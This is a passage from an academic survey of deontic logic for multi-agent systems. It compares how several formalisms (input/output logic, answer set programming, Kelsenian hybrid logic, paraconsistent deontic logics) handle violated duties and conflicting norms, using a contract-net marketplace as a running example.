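The theory above yields O(p) and O(¬q). If it also combined them into a single duty, it would have the same pragmatic oddity as SDL. An example is the duty to keep your promise and apologise for breaking it, which nobody could fulfil. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo locate the oddity in the combined duty and see nothing odd in having both duties at once.

The simplest remedy is never to combine duties, but in a rule-based system, a rule that depends on a combined duty could then fail to apply. For example, a marketplace might grant extra time to any agent that has to both bid and post a deposit. Another remedy is to sort duties into classes and combine only those within a class, as logics with separate operators for ideal and actual duties do. The 2021 paper takes up Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre's proposal to combine duties only if neither depends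 on the violation of the other.

The logic tests this by looking at the order of steps in a proof. O(a ∧ b) is provable if

- the proof already contains O(a) and O(b),
- ¬b does not occur before O(a), and
- ¬a does not occur before O(b).

In the promise example, the rule for apologising applies only if the promise is broken. Every proof of the duty to apologise therefore includes the breach as an earlier step, and the two duties do not combine. For the same reason, the marketplace has no duty to bring about complete bidding without a contract.

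Only one proof needs to pass. Suppose you also owe your friend an apology for another offence. Then you can derive the duty to apologise from that offence before the broken promise appears in the proof, and the combined duty follows. This seems right, because you could have kept the promise and still apologised.

The test also detects dependence that is hard to see in the rules. Suppose one rule requires both silent and punctual agents to file an explanation, but another forbids agents in good standing to file one. Agents are normally in good standing, but silence is a defeater for that conclusion. The rule requiring an explanation does not mention silence, but the duty arises only because silence removes the good standing that would otherwise block it. Any proof of the duty must therefore include the silence, so the logic will not combine the duty to explain with the duty to bid.

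To run the test, a program removes the violation from the theory, along with every rule that could establish it, and checks whether the other duty still holds. It repeats this for each part of each combined duty. With n atoms, r rules, and m combined duties of at most k parts, this adds on the order of m × k × n × r steps. There are about 2ⁿ possible combinations of n atoms, too many to check in polynomial time, so the program checks only those that occur in the rules or that a user asks about. According to the paper, the algorithm is not optimal, but real rule sets probably contain few combined duties, most of them short.

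The test is too strict in some cases. Suppose a tenant must pay the rent, and must pay interest if the rent is not paid. The duty to pay interest depends on the missed rent, so the logic does not combine the two duties, although a tenant in arrears can and should pay both. The designer can fix this by using separate atoms for "pay on time" and "pay the arrears". The duties to pay the arrears and the interest then both depend on the missed date, and neither depends on the violation of the other, so they can be combined. The designer has to draw such distinctions by hand because the logic has no built-in representation of time.

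### Norms as constraints that can give way

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming in which a program's rules determine a collection of possible worlds, called answer sets. Its two kinds of negation are `-p`, which means that p is false, and `not p`, which means that the program cannot establish p. A rule with nothing before `:-` is a constraint, which eliminates every answer set that satisfies what follows.

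Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write an obligation to do p as the constraint `:- not p`. On its own this would make violations impossible, so they let the constraint give way when the program has independent grounds for a violation. Their encoding of Chisholm's set has four lines, which for the marketplace become:

```
-all_bid :- not all_bid, not -all_bid.
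:- all_bid, not award.
:- -all_bid, not -award.
-all_bid.
```

The first line is the bidding norm. It rules out any answer set that contains neither `all_bid` nor `-all_bid`, because the line would then derive `-all_bid` and make its own condition false. It has no effect here because the last line already makes `-all_bid` true. The remaining constraints are the award norm and the withholding norm. If the user lets the program assume either `award` or `-award`, there is only one answer set, in which somebody stays silent and the initiator withholds the contract.

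In this encoding, O(p → q) and p → O(q) become the same constraint, which removes the choice between them that caused so much trouble in SDL. Gupta and colleagues apply the method to several other puzzles, including the gentle murderer and the dog with its warning sign.

The result is consistent and gives the right instruction, but nothing in the answer set marks the silence as a violation. Gupta and colleagues describe the broken obligation as dropped, and they count needing no violation constant as an advantage over Anderson's reduction. But an institution that wants to sanction the silent agent needs such a constant. A longer version of their program nearly provides one, the atom `ignore_obligation`, which becomes true when the agent breaks the first norm.

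The withholding norm, by contrast, is an ordinary constraint here, so the program has no answer set if the initiator awards a contract after a silence. Every norm that an agent might break needs its own provision that lets the program have an answer set after a violation.

In the longest example from Gupta and colleagues, Jones borrows Smith's car and must return it. If he returns it, he must do so by noon and with about the same battery charge, unless the battery needs replacing. The duties have exceptions if the car is wrecked, if Jones falls ill, or if he has no money to charge the battery. Gupta and colleagues work through eight stories with the program s(CASP), which also prints a justification for each answer. In one story, Jones falls ill at 8:00 and returns the car at 14:00, with the charge down from 200 to 195. The program reports only a failure to return the car by noon, since it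 allows a loss of less than 5% of the charge. In another, he returns the car at 10:00 with a charge of 150 because he is broke, and the program reports only the loss of charge.

In all eight stories, whenever Jones breaks a duty, one of the listed excuses applies. If he returned the car at 14:00 without an excuse, nothing would lift the constraint, and the program would have no answer set. The car example handles justified exceptions well but treats an ordinary breach as impossible, as a hard constraint would. Adding a catch-all atom for unexcused lateness would solve this, but that atom would again be a violation constant.

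### Agents that weigh penalties

An agent may also need to choose which norm to break. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, consider agents that cannot achieve an urgent goal, such as a rescue, with any compliant plan. They also want to help policymakers simulate people, who often break rules when the penalty is small.

Tummala and Inclezan start from AOPL, a policy language that Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published in 2008. Its statements permit, forbid or require actions. Strict statements override conflicting defeasible ones, and the designer can state preferences between defeasible statements. If two defeasible statements conflict and the designer has stated no preference, AOPL produces two answer sets, one for each outcome, whereas defeasible deontic logic would draw neither conclusion. Tummala and Inclezan regard such a policy as a design flaw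 and assume that policies are unambiguous. Their extension, AOPL-P, attaches penalties to statements, and a translator turns the extended policy into an answer set program for planning.

In earlier work, Harders and Inclezan gave agents three attitudes to policy. A Safe agent looks first for plans with a high share of explicitly permitted actions, and a Normal agent looks first for short plans. Neither does anything forbidden. A Risky agent takes the shortest plan and ignores the policy, so it does not distinguish minor offences from serious ones.

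The traffic example shows why this matters. A self-driving car moves between 14 locations under rules with penalties of 1 to 3 points. Where the limit is below 55 mph, the penalty for speeding is 1 point for exceeding it by less than 10 mph, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph, and 3 points for 20 mph or more, with a tolerance of 5 mph. Rolling past a stop sign costs 2 points. Entering a closed road, crossing on a red light or failing to stop for pedestrians costs 3. The car has to get from location 6 to location 1, and the Risky agent has several plans of four moves each:

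| Plan | Norms broken | Points |
|---|---|---|
| drive past crossing pedestrians | stopping for pedestrians; possibly the red light | 3 or 6 |
| take a closed road, then drive at 65 mph where the limit is 45 | closed road; speed limit | 6 |
| take the same closed road, then drive at 45 mph | closed road | 3 |

The Risky agent treats all of these as equally good. An agent that adds up penalties will choose the third plan over the second, because speeding only adds to the penalty. On this scale, however, driving past pedestrians on a green light carries the same penalty as entering a closed road. Tummala and Inclezan recognise that the scale is too coarse and refine the penalties for the rules that protect pedestrians and school buses. They use the scale only as an illustration and would leave the real values to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

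In experiments in two domains, the new framework reportedly produced better plans than the old one, and in some cases found them faster. In the traffic domain, it chose a sensible driving speed and avoided actions that might harm people, neither of which the older planner considered. The improvement follows fairly directly from the design, since a planner that counts penalties should incur lower penalties than one that counts only moves. How good the plans are in any other sense depends on the numbers the designer supplies.

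In AOPL-P, the agent considers penalties before it acts, and the program can list which rules a plan broke and the penalty for each. In a chain such as bid ⊗ late bid ⊗ fine, by contrast, paying the fine is itself a duty, which the agent can fulfil or violate. Penalties like those in AOPL-P are enough for an agent that has to plan its way through an emergency, but a marketplace that has to collect the fine also needs a norm that obliges the agent to pay.

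## Norms treated as objects without truth values

The withholding norm requires the initiator to award nothing when bids are missing. It does not describe what the initiator does, so it is hard to say what would make it true or false. Most deontic logics nevertheless represent norms as formulas, which have truth values. Some logicians think the problems with formalizing broken duties arise from this choice, and they instead represent norms as objects without truth values.

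### Whether a norm can be true

The command "John, leave the room!" describes nothing, so it is neither true nor false. If norms resemble this command, ordinary logic seems not to apply to them, because a valid inference carries truth from premises to conclusion, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true, and words like "and" and "not" operate on truth values. Yet people do reason with norms, for example when they conclude from the silence that the initiator must withhold the contract. Logicians call this puzzle Jørgensen's dilemma, and Pigozzi and van der Torre say it greatly influenced deontic logic.

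The usual reply distinguishes a norm from a statement about norms. "According to the marketplace's rules, this agent ought to bid" is true if the rules require a bid and false otherwise. The formula O(p) can stand for such a statement, and "and" and "not" then keep their ordinary meaning. Broersen and colleagues describe this as the mainstream approach. Jörg Hansen has developed the alternative, a logic of imperatives.

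The reply explains how a formula with O can have a truth value, but it leaves open what makes the formula true or false. If a rule makes "this agent ought to bid" true, one would expect the model to contain that rule, but an SDL model contains only worlds and a relation that picks out the ideal ones. Pigozzi and van der Torre argue that norms, not ideal worlds, should determine which normative statements are true.

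Braga and colleagues go further and blame the inconsistency of SDL on interpreting norms as formulas. This explains the redundancy in SDL well. The formula p → O(q) is true whenever p is false, which is why the award norm followed from the silence, and a norm without a truth value can't be true merely because p is false. But their account explains the contradiction poorly. The marketplace's rules are consistent in preference models, even though conditional obligations have truth values there. In input/output logic norms have no truth values, but two of its four standard versions still break down after the silence unless one adds a constraint.

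### Facts in, duties out

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. As Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, explain, they wanted an account of conditional norms that does not presume that directives have truth values. They write a norm as a pair (a, x), where a is the condition and x the duty. Both parts are ordinary formulas, but, as *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) notes, the pair itself is neither true nor false. With ⊤ for a tautology, the marketplace's norms are

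(⊤, p), (p, q) and (¬p, ¬q).

Given a set G of norms and a set A of facts, the logic computes an output, out(G, A), which contains what ought to be the case. Normative statements come in at this point: O(x) is true, given G and A, if x is in the output. The simplest operation has three steps:

1. Take all the logical consequences of the facts, Cn(A).
2. Collect the duties of all norms whose conditions are among these consequences.
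3. Take all the logical consequences of the duties.

In symbols, out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where G(B) is the set of duties whose conditions are in B. The facts in A do not automatically reappear in the output, so an agent's silence does not by itself create a duty to be silent.

Pigozzi and van der Torre set out three stronger operations. The operation out₂ adds reasoning by cases. It therefore yields the duty to publish prices that defeasible deontic logic could not derive before anyone knew whether all agents would bid. The operation out₃ lets duties serve as conditions for further norms, which is deontic detachment. Its definition is

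out₃(G, A) = the intersection of all Cn(G(B)), where B contains A, is closed under logical consequence and contains G(B).

B must include the facts, everything that follows from them, and every duty that B itself triggers. The operation out₄ has both features.

The table lists the duties from which the rest of each output follows:

| Operation | Before anyone has bid | After the silence |
|---|---|---|
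| out₁ | p | p, ¬q |
| out₂ | p | p, ¬q |
| out₃ | p, q | everything |
| out₄ | p, q | everything |

After the silence, B in the definition of out₃ must contain ¬p as a fact and p as a duty. These contradict each other, so B contains every formula and triggers all three norms. The output then includes both q and ¬q, from which everything follows. The two weaker operations avoid this, but their output contains p ∧ ¬q, which is the pragmatic oddity again and requires complete bidding when that is no longer possible.

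### Keeping the output consistent with the facts

In *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), Makinson and van der Torre resolve conflicts between the output and the input A by cutting back the set of norms G. They take the subsets H of G for which out(H, A) is consistent with A, and keep only the maximal ones, to which one can't add another norm from G without losing consistency. In the version that Pigozzi and van der Torre apply to Chisholm's set, a proposition is obligatory if it is in the output of every maximal subset.

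In the marketplace, A is {¬p}. Any subset that contains the bidding norm outputs p and so conflicts with the facts. Without that norm, the only one triggered is (¬p, ¬q), which outputs ¬q. There is therefore just one maximal subset,

H = {(p, q), (¬p, ¬q)},

and under all four operations the initiator has a duty to withhold the contract and none to award it.

The marketplace's three norms are also independent. Pigozzi and van der Torre count a norm as redundant if adding it to the others does not change the constrained output, whatever the facts. The bidding norm changes the output when there are no relevant facts, the award norm when everyone has bid, and the withholding norm after a silence.

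The constraint removes the duty to bid from the output, so the output alone doesn't show whether anybody has violated that duty. But the norm is still in G, and a program can check each pair (a, x) there directly. It counts a pair as broken if the facts imply both a and ¬x. If every bidder has its own pair, this check identifies the silent agent, and the constraint suspends only that agent's duty.

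As with the contexts in preference models, the procedure's input should contain only settled facts. Otherwise, a bidder could cancel its duty to bid by entering its silence before the deadline. The result also depends on how the drafter divides the rules into norms. Suppose an agent must bid and post a deposit, and it stays silent. If the drafter wrote both duties as one norm, (⊤, bid ∧ deposit), the constraint removes the whole norm, and the agent no longer has to post the deposit. If the drafter wrote them as two norms, the duty to post the deposit remains.

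### Duties that depend on other agents

Before anyone has bid, out₃ gives the initiator a duty to award a contract, because it treats the duty to bid as if the agents had fulfilled it. Makinson doubted that this is right when different agents bear the duties. In an example he credits to Sven Ove Hansson, John owes Peter $1000 and must pay him, and if John pays, Peter must write a receipt. Nobody would conclude from the debt alone that Peter must write a receipt now. But the same kind of chain looks fine when one author has to format a manuscript. If the text area is 25 by 15 cm, the main text must be in 12 point, and if the main text is in 12 point, the references must be in 10 point. The author can conclude from the size of the text area that the references must be in 10 point.

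Pigozzi and van der Torre propose that agents assume that they themselves will comply with norms, but not that others will. Each norm is a duty for one agent, and the program computes each agent's duties separately. It first discards any norm whose duty is inconsistent with the facts and the norm's condition taken together. It then applies the agent's remaining norms repeatedly, using the facts and the duties already derived for that agent, but not other agents' duties, to satisfy the norms' conditions. Finally, it collects the results for all agents.

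Conditions in this system can only be conjunctions, so the marketplace needs a withholding norm for each bidder. With two bidders, the initiator has no duty at first, because neither its own duties nor the facts establish that anyone has bid. If the first bidder stays silent, the program discards that bidder's norm, since the duty to bid now contradicts the facts. The second bidder still has to bid, and the initiator must withhold the contract. This seems the most natural result for a marketplace where no participant controls the others.

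### A constraint for each norm

Constrained input/output logic applies one set of constraints to all norms, whereas *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) gives each norm its own. It builds on default logic, a formalism for drawing plausible conclusions that new information can overturn. Each norm has a condition B, constraints C₁, …, Cₙ and a conclusion D. A norm applies if B holds, as a fact or as an obligation depending on the type of norm, and if the obligations derived by applying the norms do not rule out any of its constraints. When the only constraint is D itself, a norm whose condition holds applies unless D conflicts with the agent's other obligations.

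Piazza and Sabatini reason with such norms using sequents, the lines of a formal proof that record which conclusions follow from which premises. Each sequent has two extra sets of formulas, the first listing what the premises must imply and the second what they must not. A reader can therefore check at any line whether the proof meets the conditions and constraints of the norms it uses. In one of their examples, a man who prays must wear tefillin unless it is night, so "it is night" goes into the second set.

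For the marketplace, let each norm have a factual condition and its own duty as its constraint. After the silence, the calculus yields the obligations p and ¬q. The duty to bid survives because the constraint compares it with other obligations, not with the fact of the silence. The violation therefore still appears as a conflict between an obligation and a fact. But the derived obligations are closed under classical logic, so they also include p ∧ ¬q, as they did under out₁.

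If the award norm has a deontic rather than a factual condition, so that it applies whenever agents *ought* to bid, it conflicts with the withholding norm. There are then two maximal consistent sets of obligations, one with q and one with ¬q. Piazza and Sabatini reason credulously, accepting any obligation that belongs to at least one such set, so the initiator could justify either awarding the contract or withholding it.

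### Norms as worlds

Braga and colleagues, whose paper supplied the marketplace example, deny norms truth values by making them worlds in a model. They take their view of norms from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that law consists of norms about what ought to happen, not of facts that one can observe. On their reading of Kelsen, "the law" is a set of individual norms, each created to bring about some desired behaviour. They adopt three commitments from an earlier analysis of his work:

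- The individuals that the logic is about are norms.
- A reflexive and transitive relation of precedence orders them.
- Norms in different normative systems can have connections with one another.

Their paper uses only the first two.

Hybrid logic, a modal logic with special symbols called nominals, can represent norms as objects. A nominal is true at exactly one world and so serves as its name. If a is a nominal, a : φ means that φ is true at the world named a. A norm can then be represented as a world named n₁, which includes it in the model without making it true or false.

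For the second commitment, Braga and colleagues use intuitionistic hybrid logic. Its models contain states of knowledge ordered by ≤, and whatever is true at a state remains true at every higher state. The formula ¬p is true at a state only if p is false there and at every higher state. Braga and colleagues argue that classical hybrid logic lacks the ordering they need. This argument is not compelling, because a designer could add an ordering relation to a classical model without changing the logic of "not" and "if".

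A Kelsenian normative multi-agent system is then a model with six components:

| Component | Meaning | In the Contract Net |
|---|---|---|
| N | the norms and their combinations | n₁, n₂, n₃, n₁⊓n₂, n₁⊓n₂⊓n₃ |
| ≤ | precedence among them | see below |
| D | states of the agent system | Recognized, Announced, Bade, Awarded |
| ∅ | equivalences between states | none |
| Rₙ, for each n in N | transitions, labelled with actions and agents | recognize, announce, bid, award |
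| V | which atomic propositions are true in which states | none are |

At the world n₁, the system "upholds" the first norm, meaning that its transitions comply with that norm. The symbol ⊓ stands for the meet of two worlds, the highest world that lies below both. The ordering looks like this:

```
n₁       n₂
  \     /
   n₁⊓n₂       n₃
        \     /
       n₁⊓n₂⊓n₃
```

At n₁⊓n₂, complying with both the bidding norm and the award norm is obligatory. Braga and colleagues describe n₃, the withholding norm, as the world in which ¬p holds. The lowest world combines all three norms, and "all agents bid" is not true there. No contradiction arises, because nothing in the model corresponds to O(q) or O(¬q).

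### Whether the model yields a duty

Without O(q) and O(¬q), the contradiction disappears, but the initiator also has no instruction. The withholding norm has a condition, ¬p, and a duty, ¬q, but the description of n₃ includes only the condition. If the marketplace had the opposite norm, requiring a contract when bids are missing, Braga and colleagues' method would produce exactly the same world.

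Under this definition, ¬p also cannot distinguish n₃ from the other norms. V assigns truth values to propositions in the states of the agent system, without reference to norms, so an atomic proposition has the same value at n₁ as at n₃. In the example V is empty, so p is false and ¬p is true everywhere, including at the norm that requires everyone to bid. In the truth clauses, moreover, a nominal names a state of the agent system, while the definition puts norms among the ordered worlds, so the nominals do not name norms after all.

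One could try to derive the duty from the transitions instead. Suppose we add a state for incomplete bidding, let V record where q is true, and let each relation Rₙ contain only transitions that comply with n. At n₃, no transition from the new state leads to a contract, so the formula □¬q, "no contract in any next state", is true there, and one can read it as the duty to withhold. Compliance works much as in Ågotnes and colleagues' normative systems, which delete the transitions that a compliant agent avoids.

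This works at n₃ but fails at the lowest world, where all three norms are supposed to apply together. The bidding norm alone does not forbid awarding a contract on incomplete bids, so □¬q is false at n₁. Truth persists upwards in intuitionistic models, and n₁ is above the lowest world, so □¬q must be false at the lowest world too. In general, a combination of norms can make a formula true only if each norm does so separately. Adding norms therefore removes duties when it should add them. Fixing this would require giving up either the upward persistence of truth, which is central to intuitionistic logic, or the placing of combined norms below their parts.

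### Hill's taxonomy and the permission not to bid

Braga and colleagues also use their models to represent conflicts between norms. Under a common test, two norms conflict if an agent cannot comply with both. This test leaves out permissions, because an agent cannot obey a permission. In a 1987 taxonomy, H. Hamner Hill replaced obedience with the broader notion of conformity. A permission has two conformity statements, one for an agent that uses it and one for an agent that does not. If one norm forbids an act and another permits it, the prohibition conflicts with using the permission.

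Hill distinguished three kinds of conflict:

- In a normative contradiction, an agent has duties that it cannot jointly fulfil.
- In a normative collision, there is no logical inconsistency, but one norm frustrates the function of another, as when a permission clashes with a prohibition. Collisions can also involve norms that confer powers instead of imposing duties.
- In a normative competition, the conflicting norms belong to different normative systems.

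Braga and colleagues leave competition aside because they consider a single system. They classify the marketplace after the silence as a contradiction, which seems wrong by the test just described. The agents can comply with all three norms if everybody bids and the initiator awards a contract. The silence violates one norm rather than creating a conflict between several. The situation looks like a contradiction only because SDL derives both O(q) and O(¬q) from it.

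Their example of a collision is a better fit. The marketplace adds a permission not to bid, while the bidding norm stays in force. The new model has a world n₄, where agents use the permission, and a world n̄₄, where they do not. It also contains meets and joins of these worlds with the three norms, forming a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a meet and a join. Since the duty to bid fails when agents use the permission, the bidding norm collides with n₄.

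The lowest world in this lattice is n₁⊓n₂⊓n₃⊓n₄⊓n̄₄, which combines bidding with not bidding. Braga and colleagues write that this world satisfies ⊥, or falsehood, but under their own truth clause for ⊥, no world can. If this one did, so would every world above it, and the model would be useless.

The notation would make sense if the elements of the lattice were propositions instead of worlds. In a lattice of propositions, the meet is conjunction and the lowest element is ⊥, so "bid and do not bid" belongs at the bottom. But then norms would be propositions and have truth values, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

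The paper also assigns ⊥ to n₃⊓n̄₄, which combines the withholding norm with agents that choose to bid. These do not conflict, since an initiator complies with the withholding norm when everybody bids. They appear to conflict because the model identifies the norm with its condition, the missing bid, so a designer who used this lattice to look for conflicts would find one that does not exist.

### A violation for each unlawful fact

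Another logic inspired by Kelsen starts from his view that a legal norm connects unlawful behaviour with a sanction. Kelsen called this connection "imputation" and thought it resembled causation. In *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective* (2023), Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor build on a logic of obligation they published in 2021. They write the connection as φ ⇒ δᵢ, where φ is the unlawful fact and δᵢ is an atom for the authority's disapproval. They give each such norm its own disapproval atom and reason about the arrow with the rules of out₄, whereas Anderson's reduction used a single bad state of affairs and a necessary connection.

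The marketplace's norms become:

| Norm | Unlawful fact | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| bidding norm | ¬p | δ₁ |
| award norm | p ∧ ¬q | δ₂ |
| withholding norm | ¬p ∧ q | δ₃ |

After the silence, the output is δ₁. If the initiator awards a contract anyway, the output is δ₁ and δ₃. When the output consisted of duties, out₄ failed here because the duty to bid contradicted the fact that somebody had not bid. A disapproval does not contradict the fact that triggers it, so this version needs no constraint. Its output also shows which norms the agents have broken.

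A proposition is obligatory under the norms if its negation is the weakest proposition that leads to some disapproval, or to one of several. Since ¬p (not bidding) is the weakest proposition that leads to δ₁, there is a duty to bid. The restriction to the weakest proposition avoids a fault of SDL, in which O(p) implies O(¬p → ψ) for every ψ. Not bidding in the rain also leads to δ₁, but it isn't the weakest proposition that does, so it creates no separate duty.

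In this logic, the duties that hold after the silence depend on what would trigger a *new* disapproval in that context. Given ¬p, awarding a contract adds δ₃, so the initiator has a duty not to award one. The duty to bid still holds outside that context, but the two duties do not combine into a duty to bring about p ∧ ¬q.

The definition of "weakest" in a context needs a small repair, at least in the form that Ciabattoni and colleagues give for permissions, which they motivate in the same way as the one for obligations. Let r be any unrelated atom. In the context ¬p, the proposition q ∨ (p ∧ r) also leads to δ₃ and is weaker than q. The definition's clause for excluding artificial alternatives does not exclude this one, so q would not count as the weakest and the duty to withhold would disappear. The repair is to compare propositions only within the context, where q and q ∨ (p ∧ r) are equivalent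 because p is false.

The 2023 paper adds norms of the form φ ⇒ αⱼ, where αⱼ is an approval. A permission not to bid becomes ¬p ⇒ α₁. After the silence, the output contains both δ₁ and α₁, so the authority disapproves of the silence under one norm and approves of it under another. This pair implies only that the norms conflict, which Ciabattoni and colleagues treat as one of four kinds of incoherence in a set of norms. An agent can avoid the disapproval only by not using the permission. They leave for later work on resolving conflicts the question of whether the marketplace should sanction an agent that relied on the permission.

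## Norms that cannot all be obeyed

The agents in the marketplace can obey all three of its norms, and a problem arises only when an agent stays silent. The silence is a violation because it departs from what a norm requires. A normative conflict is a clash between the norms themselves. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues) defines it as a situation in which fulfilling one norm causes the violation of another. An agent subject to both norms will break one of them whatever it does.

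### How norms come into conflict

Suppose the marketplace appoints one of its bidders to audit the bids. Bidders must bid, but auditors must not. If b stands for "this agent bids", the agent is subject to both O(b) and O(¬b):

| What the agent does | Norm broken |
|---|---|
| bids | the auditor's norm |
| does not bid | the bidder's norm |

To show that the silent agent had broken the bidding norm, the model needed the fact that it did not bid. Here the model needs no facts about the agent's behaviour. Since b ∨ ¬b is a tautology, O(b) and O(¬b) together imply

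(O(b) ∧ ¬b) ∨ (O(¬b) ∧ b),

so some violation is certain.

Santos and colleagues describe a case of the same form from a 1995 logic by Cholvy and Cuppens. A Christian ought not to kill, but a soldier ought to kill an enemy when ordered to. Each role's norms are consistent on their own, so the conflict exists only for someone who is both.

Norms can also conflict without contradicting each other. In an example from Pigozzi and van der Torre, you have promised to finish a paper today and to have dinner with a friend, but by late afternoon you no longer have time for both. Excluding such cases in advance would require that whenever two norms apply together, fulfilling one guarantees fulfilling the other, and few real rules meet that condition. Legal systems also conflict. US anti-terror law required the money transfer company SWIFT to disclose customer information that European law required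 it to keep confidential.

### Deontic explosion

In SDL, O(b) and O(¬b) contradict axiom D. Dropping D makes the two norms consistent, but K and necessitation still produce this:

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(b) | bidder's norm |
| 2 | O(¬b) | auditor's norm |
| 3 | O(b → (¬b → (b ∧ ¬b))) | necessitation, from a tautology |
| 4 | O(b ∧ ¬b) | K and modus ponens, used twice on 1–3 |
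| 5 | O((b ∧ ¬b) → ψ) | necessitation, from a tautology |
| 6 | O(ψ) | K and modus ponens, 4 and 5 |

Line 4 is an obligation to do the impossible. Line 6 is the deontic explosion, since ψ can be anything. It follows that the auditor ought to leak the other bidders' prices and also ought not to. No world contains both b and ¬b, so the agent has no acceptable worlds and everything is obligatory.

One can stop the derivation by denying that lines 1 and 2 are both true, refusing to join two duties into one at line 4, or rejecting the tautology behind line 5. One can also reject distribution, the principle that if φ implies ψ, a duty to do φ implies a duty to do ψ. The derivation uses this principle to get from line 4 to line 6.

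### Denying that duties conflict

Some philosophers hold that real duties never conflict. Pigozzi and van der Torre summarise their argument as follows: norms exist to direct behaviour, and two norms that nobody can fulfil together only confuse the person they address. On this view, axiom D is correct, and the bidder's and auditor's norms create only apparent duties until somebody works out which duty is real.

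However, the logic cannot describe a badly drafted set of rules, even though designers often want a model in order to find such mistakes. If a designer enters both norms as duties, the model is inconsistent and implies every formula, not only every duty.

Input/output logic can distinguish apparent duties from real ones. Suppose the auditor must also keep a log. There are then two maximal sets of norms with consistent output, one containing the duty to bid and the other the duty not to, and both contain the duty to keep a log. A duty holds "some things considered" if at least one of these sets requires it, and "all things considered" if every set does. The auditor therefore has a duty to bid and another not to bid, some things considered, but the only specific duty all things considered is to keep the log. The conflict does not affect unrelated duties, but the auditor still does not know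 whether to bid.

### Refusing to join duties

Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic stops the explosion at line 4, because in that logic O(φ) and O(ψ) do not imply O(φ ∧ ψ). It also blocks an inference that seems harmless, which Pigozzi and van der Torre illustrate with an example from John Horty. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and he ought not to fight, so he should conclude that he ought to perform alternative service. With f for fighting and s for alternative service, the argument combines O(f ∨ s) and O(¬f) into O((f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f), from which O(s) follows by distribution. Minimal Deontic Logic does not allow the first of these steps, so the argument fails.

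Pigozzi and van der Torre report that one can save Horty's argument by keeping the joining rule and giving up distribution instead. Strictly, one can only restrict distribution, because the last step to O(s) uses it. The restriction has to be chosen carefully, since the same pattern of reasoning yields the explosion by another route:

1. From O(b), distribution gives O(b ∨ ψ).
2. Joining this with O(¬b) gives O((b ∨ ψ) ∧ ¬b).
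3. Distribution gives O(ψ).

If ψ is compatible with ¬b, none of these lines is an obligation to do the impossible, so banning such obligations would not help. Applying distribution to a duty only when there is no duty to the contrary does help. The auditor's norm then blocks step 1, and Smith's conclusion still follows because nothing forbids him to serve without fighting. But conflicting duties lose their ordinary consequences. For example, if bidding consists of naming a price and posting a deposit, the auditor's duty to bid no longer implies a duty to post the deposit.

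### Ranking the norms

A ranking gives the agent an instruction, which the repairs above do not. If the auditor's norm outranks the bidder's, the agent must not bid. The difficulty is to say where the ranking comes from. Santos and colleagues list three principles that designers have borrowed from law:

- *Lex superior*: the norm from the higher authority prevails.
- *Lex posterior*: the more recent norm prevails.
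- *Lex specialis*: the more specific norm prevails.

These principles can conflict, as when the more recent norm is also the more general one, so the designer also has to rank them. One framework in the survey applies *lex posterior* only to norms from the same authority, because dates can mislead when authorities differ.

Cholvy and Cuppens rank whole roles instead. If "soldier" outranks "Christian", every norm for soldiers overrides every conflicting norm for Christians. This is simple but crude, because even a soldier's most trivial duty overrides the Christian ban on killing if the two conflict. Cholvy and Cuppens accept that the order may depend on the individual, especially in moral dilemmas.

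Some conflicting norms may have no correct ranking. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the resistance against the German occupation. His duties may be incomparable. In another case, someone has the same duty to each of two identical twins but can fulfil only one, so the duties are comparable but equal. A program can choose at random in either case, which would be acceptable for the twins but is harder to defend for the student.

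### Weakening negation

The tautology behind line 5 expresses the classical principle that a contradiction implies everything, which paraconsistent logics reject. In 1986, Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli applied one such logic, C₁, to duties. C₁ is the first in a hierarchy C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. They did not develop deontic versions of the other systems, but Vaz and Coniglio (2025), in *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's*, give axioms and a semantics for the whole hierarchy.

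In their simplest models, a proposition can have three values at a world: only it is true, only its negation is true, or both are true. The auditor's acceptable worlds can be ones where b and ¬b are both true and ψ is false. Then O(b), O(¬b) and O(b ∧ ¬b) all hold, but O(ψ) does not. Vaz and Coniglio call a logic with this property "deontically paraconsistent".

These logics can also define a stronger negation, ~, which behaves classically. In C₁, ~b means that b is false and free of contradiction. If "the agent is forbidden to bid" means O(~b), then a duty to bid and a ban on bidding again lead to explosion. The deontic version of C₁ therefore tolerates the conflict only if the prohibition uses the weaker negation.

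Vaz and Coniglio suggest that weak prohibitions might suit minor dilemmas, such as whether to attend a Friday class or use a friend's ticket to hear a favourite band. Weak prohibitions do not suit Sophie's dilemma, in which a prisoner in a Nazi camp must choose which of her two children to save, or both will die. In higher systems of the hierarchy, the strong negation of C₁ no longer causes an explosion. But each system has its own classical negation, and a prohibition defined with that negation still leads to an explosion. Vaz and Coniglio leave open whether the distinction between weak and strong prohibitions matters in real situations.

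Allowing acceptable worlds with both b and ¬b may matter little for software. A marketplace either has a bid from the agent on file or does not, so it is hard to say what state of the system such a world would describe. This repair also loses Horty's inference that Smith ought to serve. If Smith both fights and does not fight in every acceptable world, "fight or serve" and "not fight" are true there even if he never serves. To recover the inference, the designer has to add the assumption that "Smith fights" behaves classically.

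### Choosing the smallest violation

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* accepts that norms can conflict and addresses what an agent should do when they do. It begins with a small part of Chellas's logic, in which a duty or prohibition can apply only to an atomic proposition or to another norm. The restriction follows the Mīmāṃsā school of Sanskrit philosophy, which held that a command has a single goal.

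The auditor is now subject to both O(b) and F(b), where F means "forbidden". Classical logic can treat these as two unrelated atoms, so they do not contradict each other. This language does not include the formula O(b ∧ ¬b), so the explosion cannot start. It also does not include O(f ∨ s), so it cannot express Horty's example.

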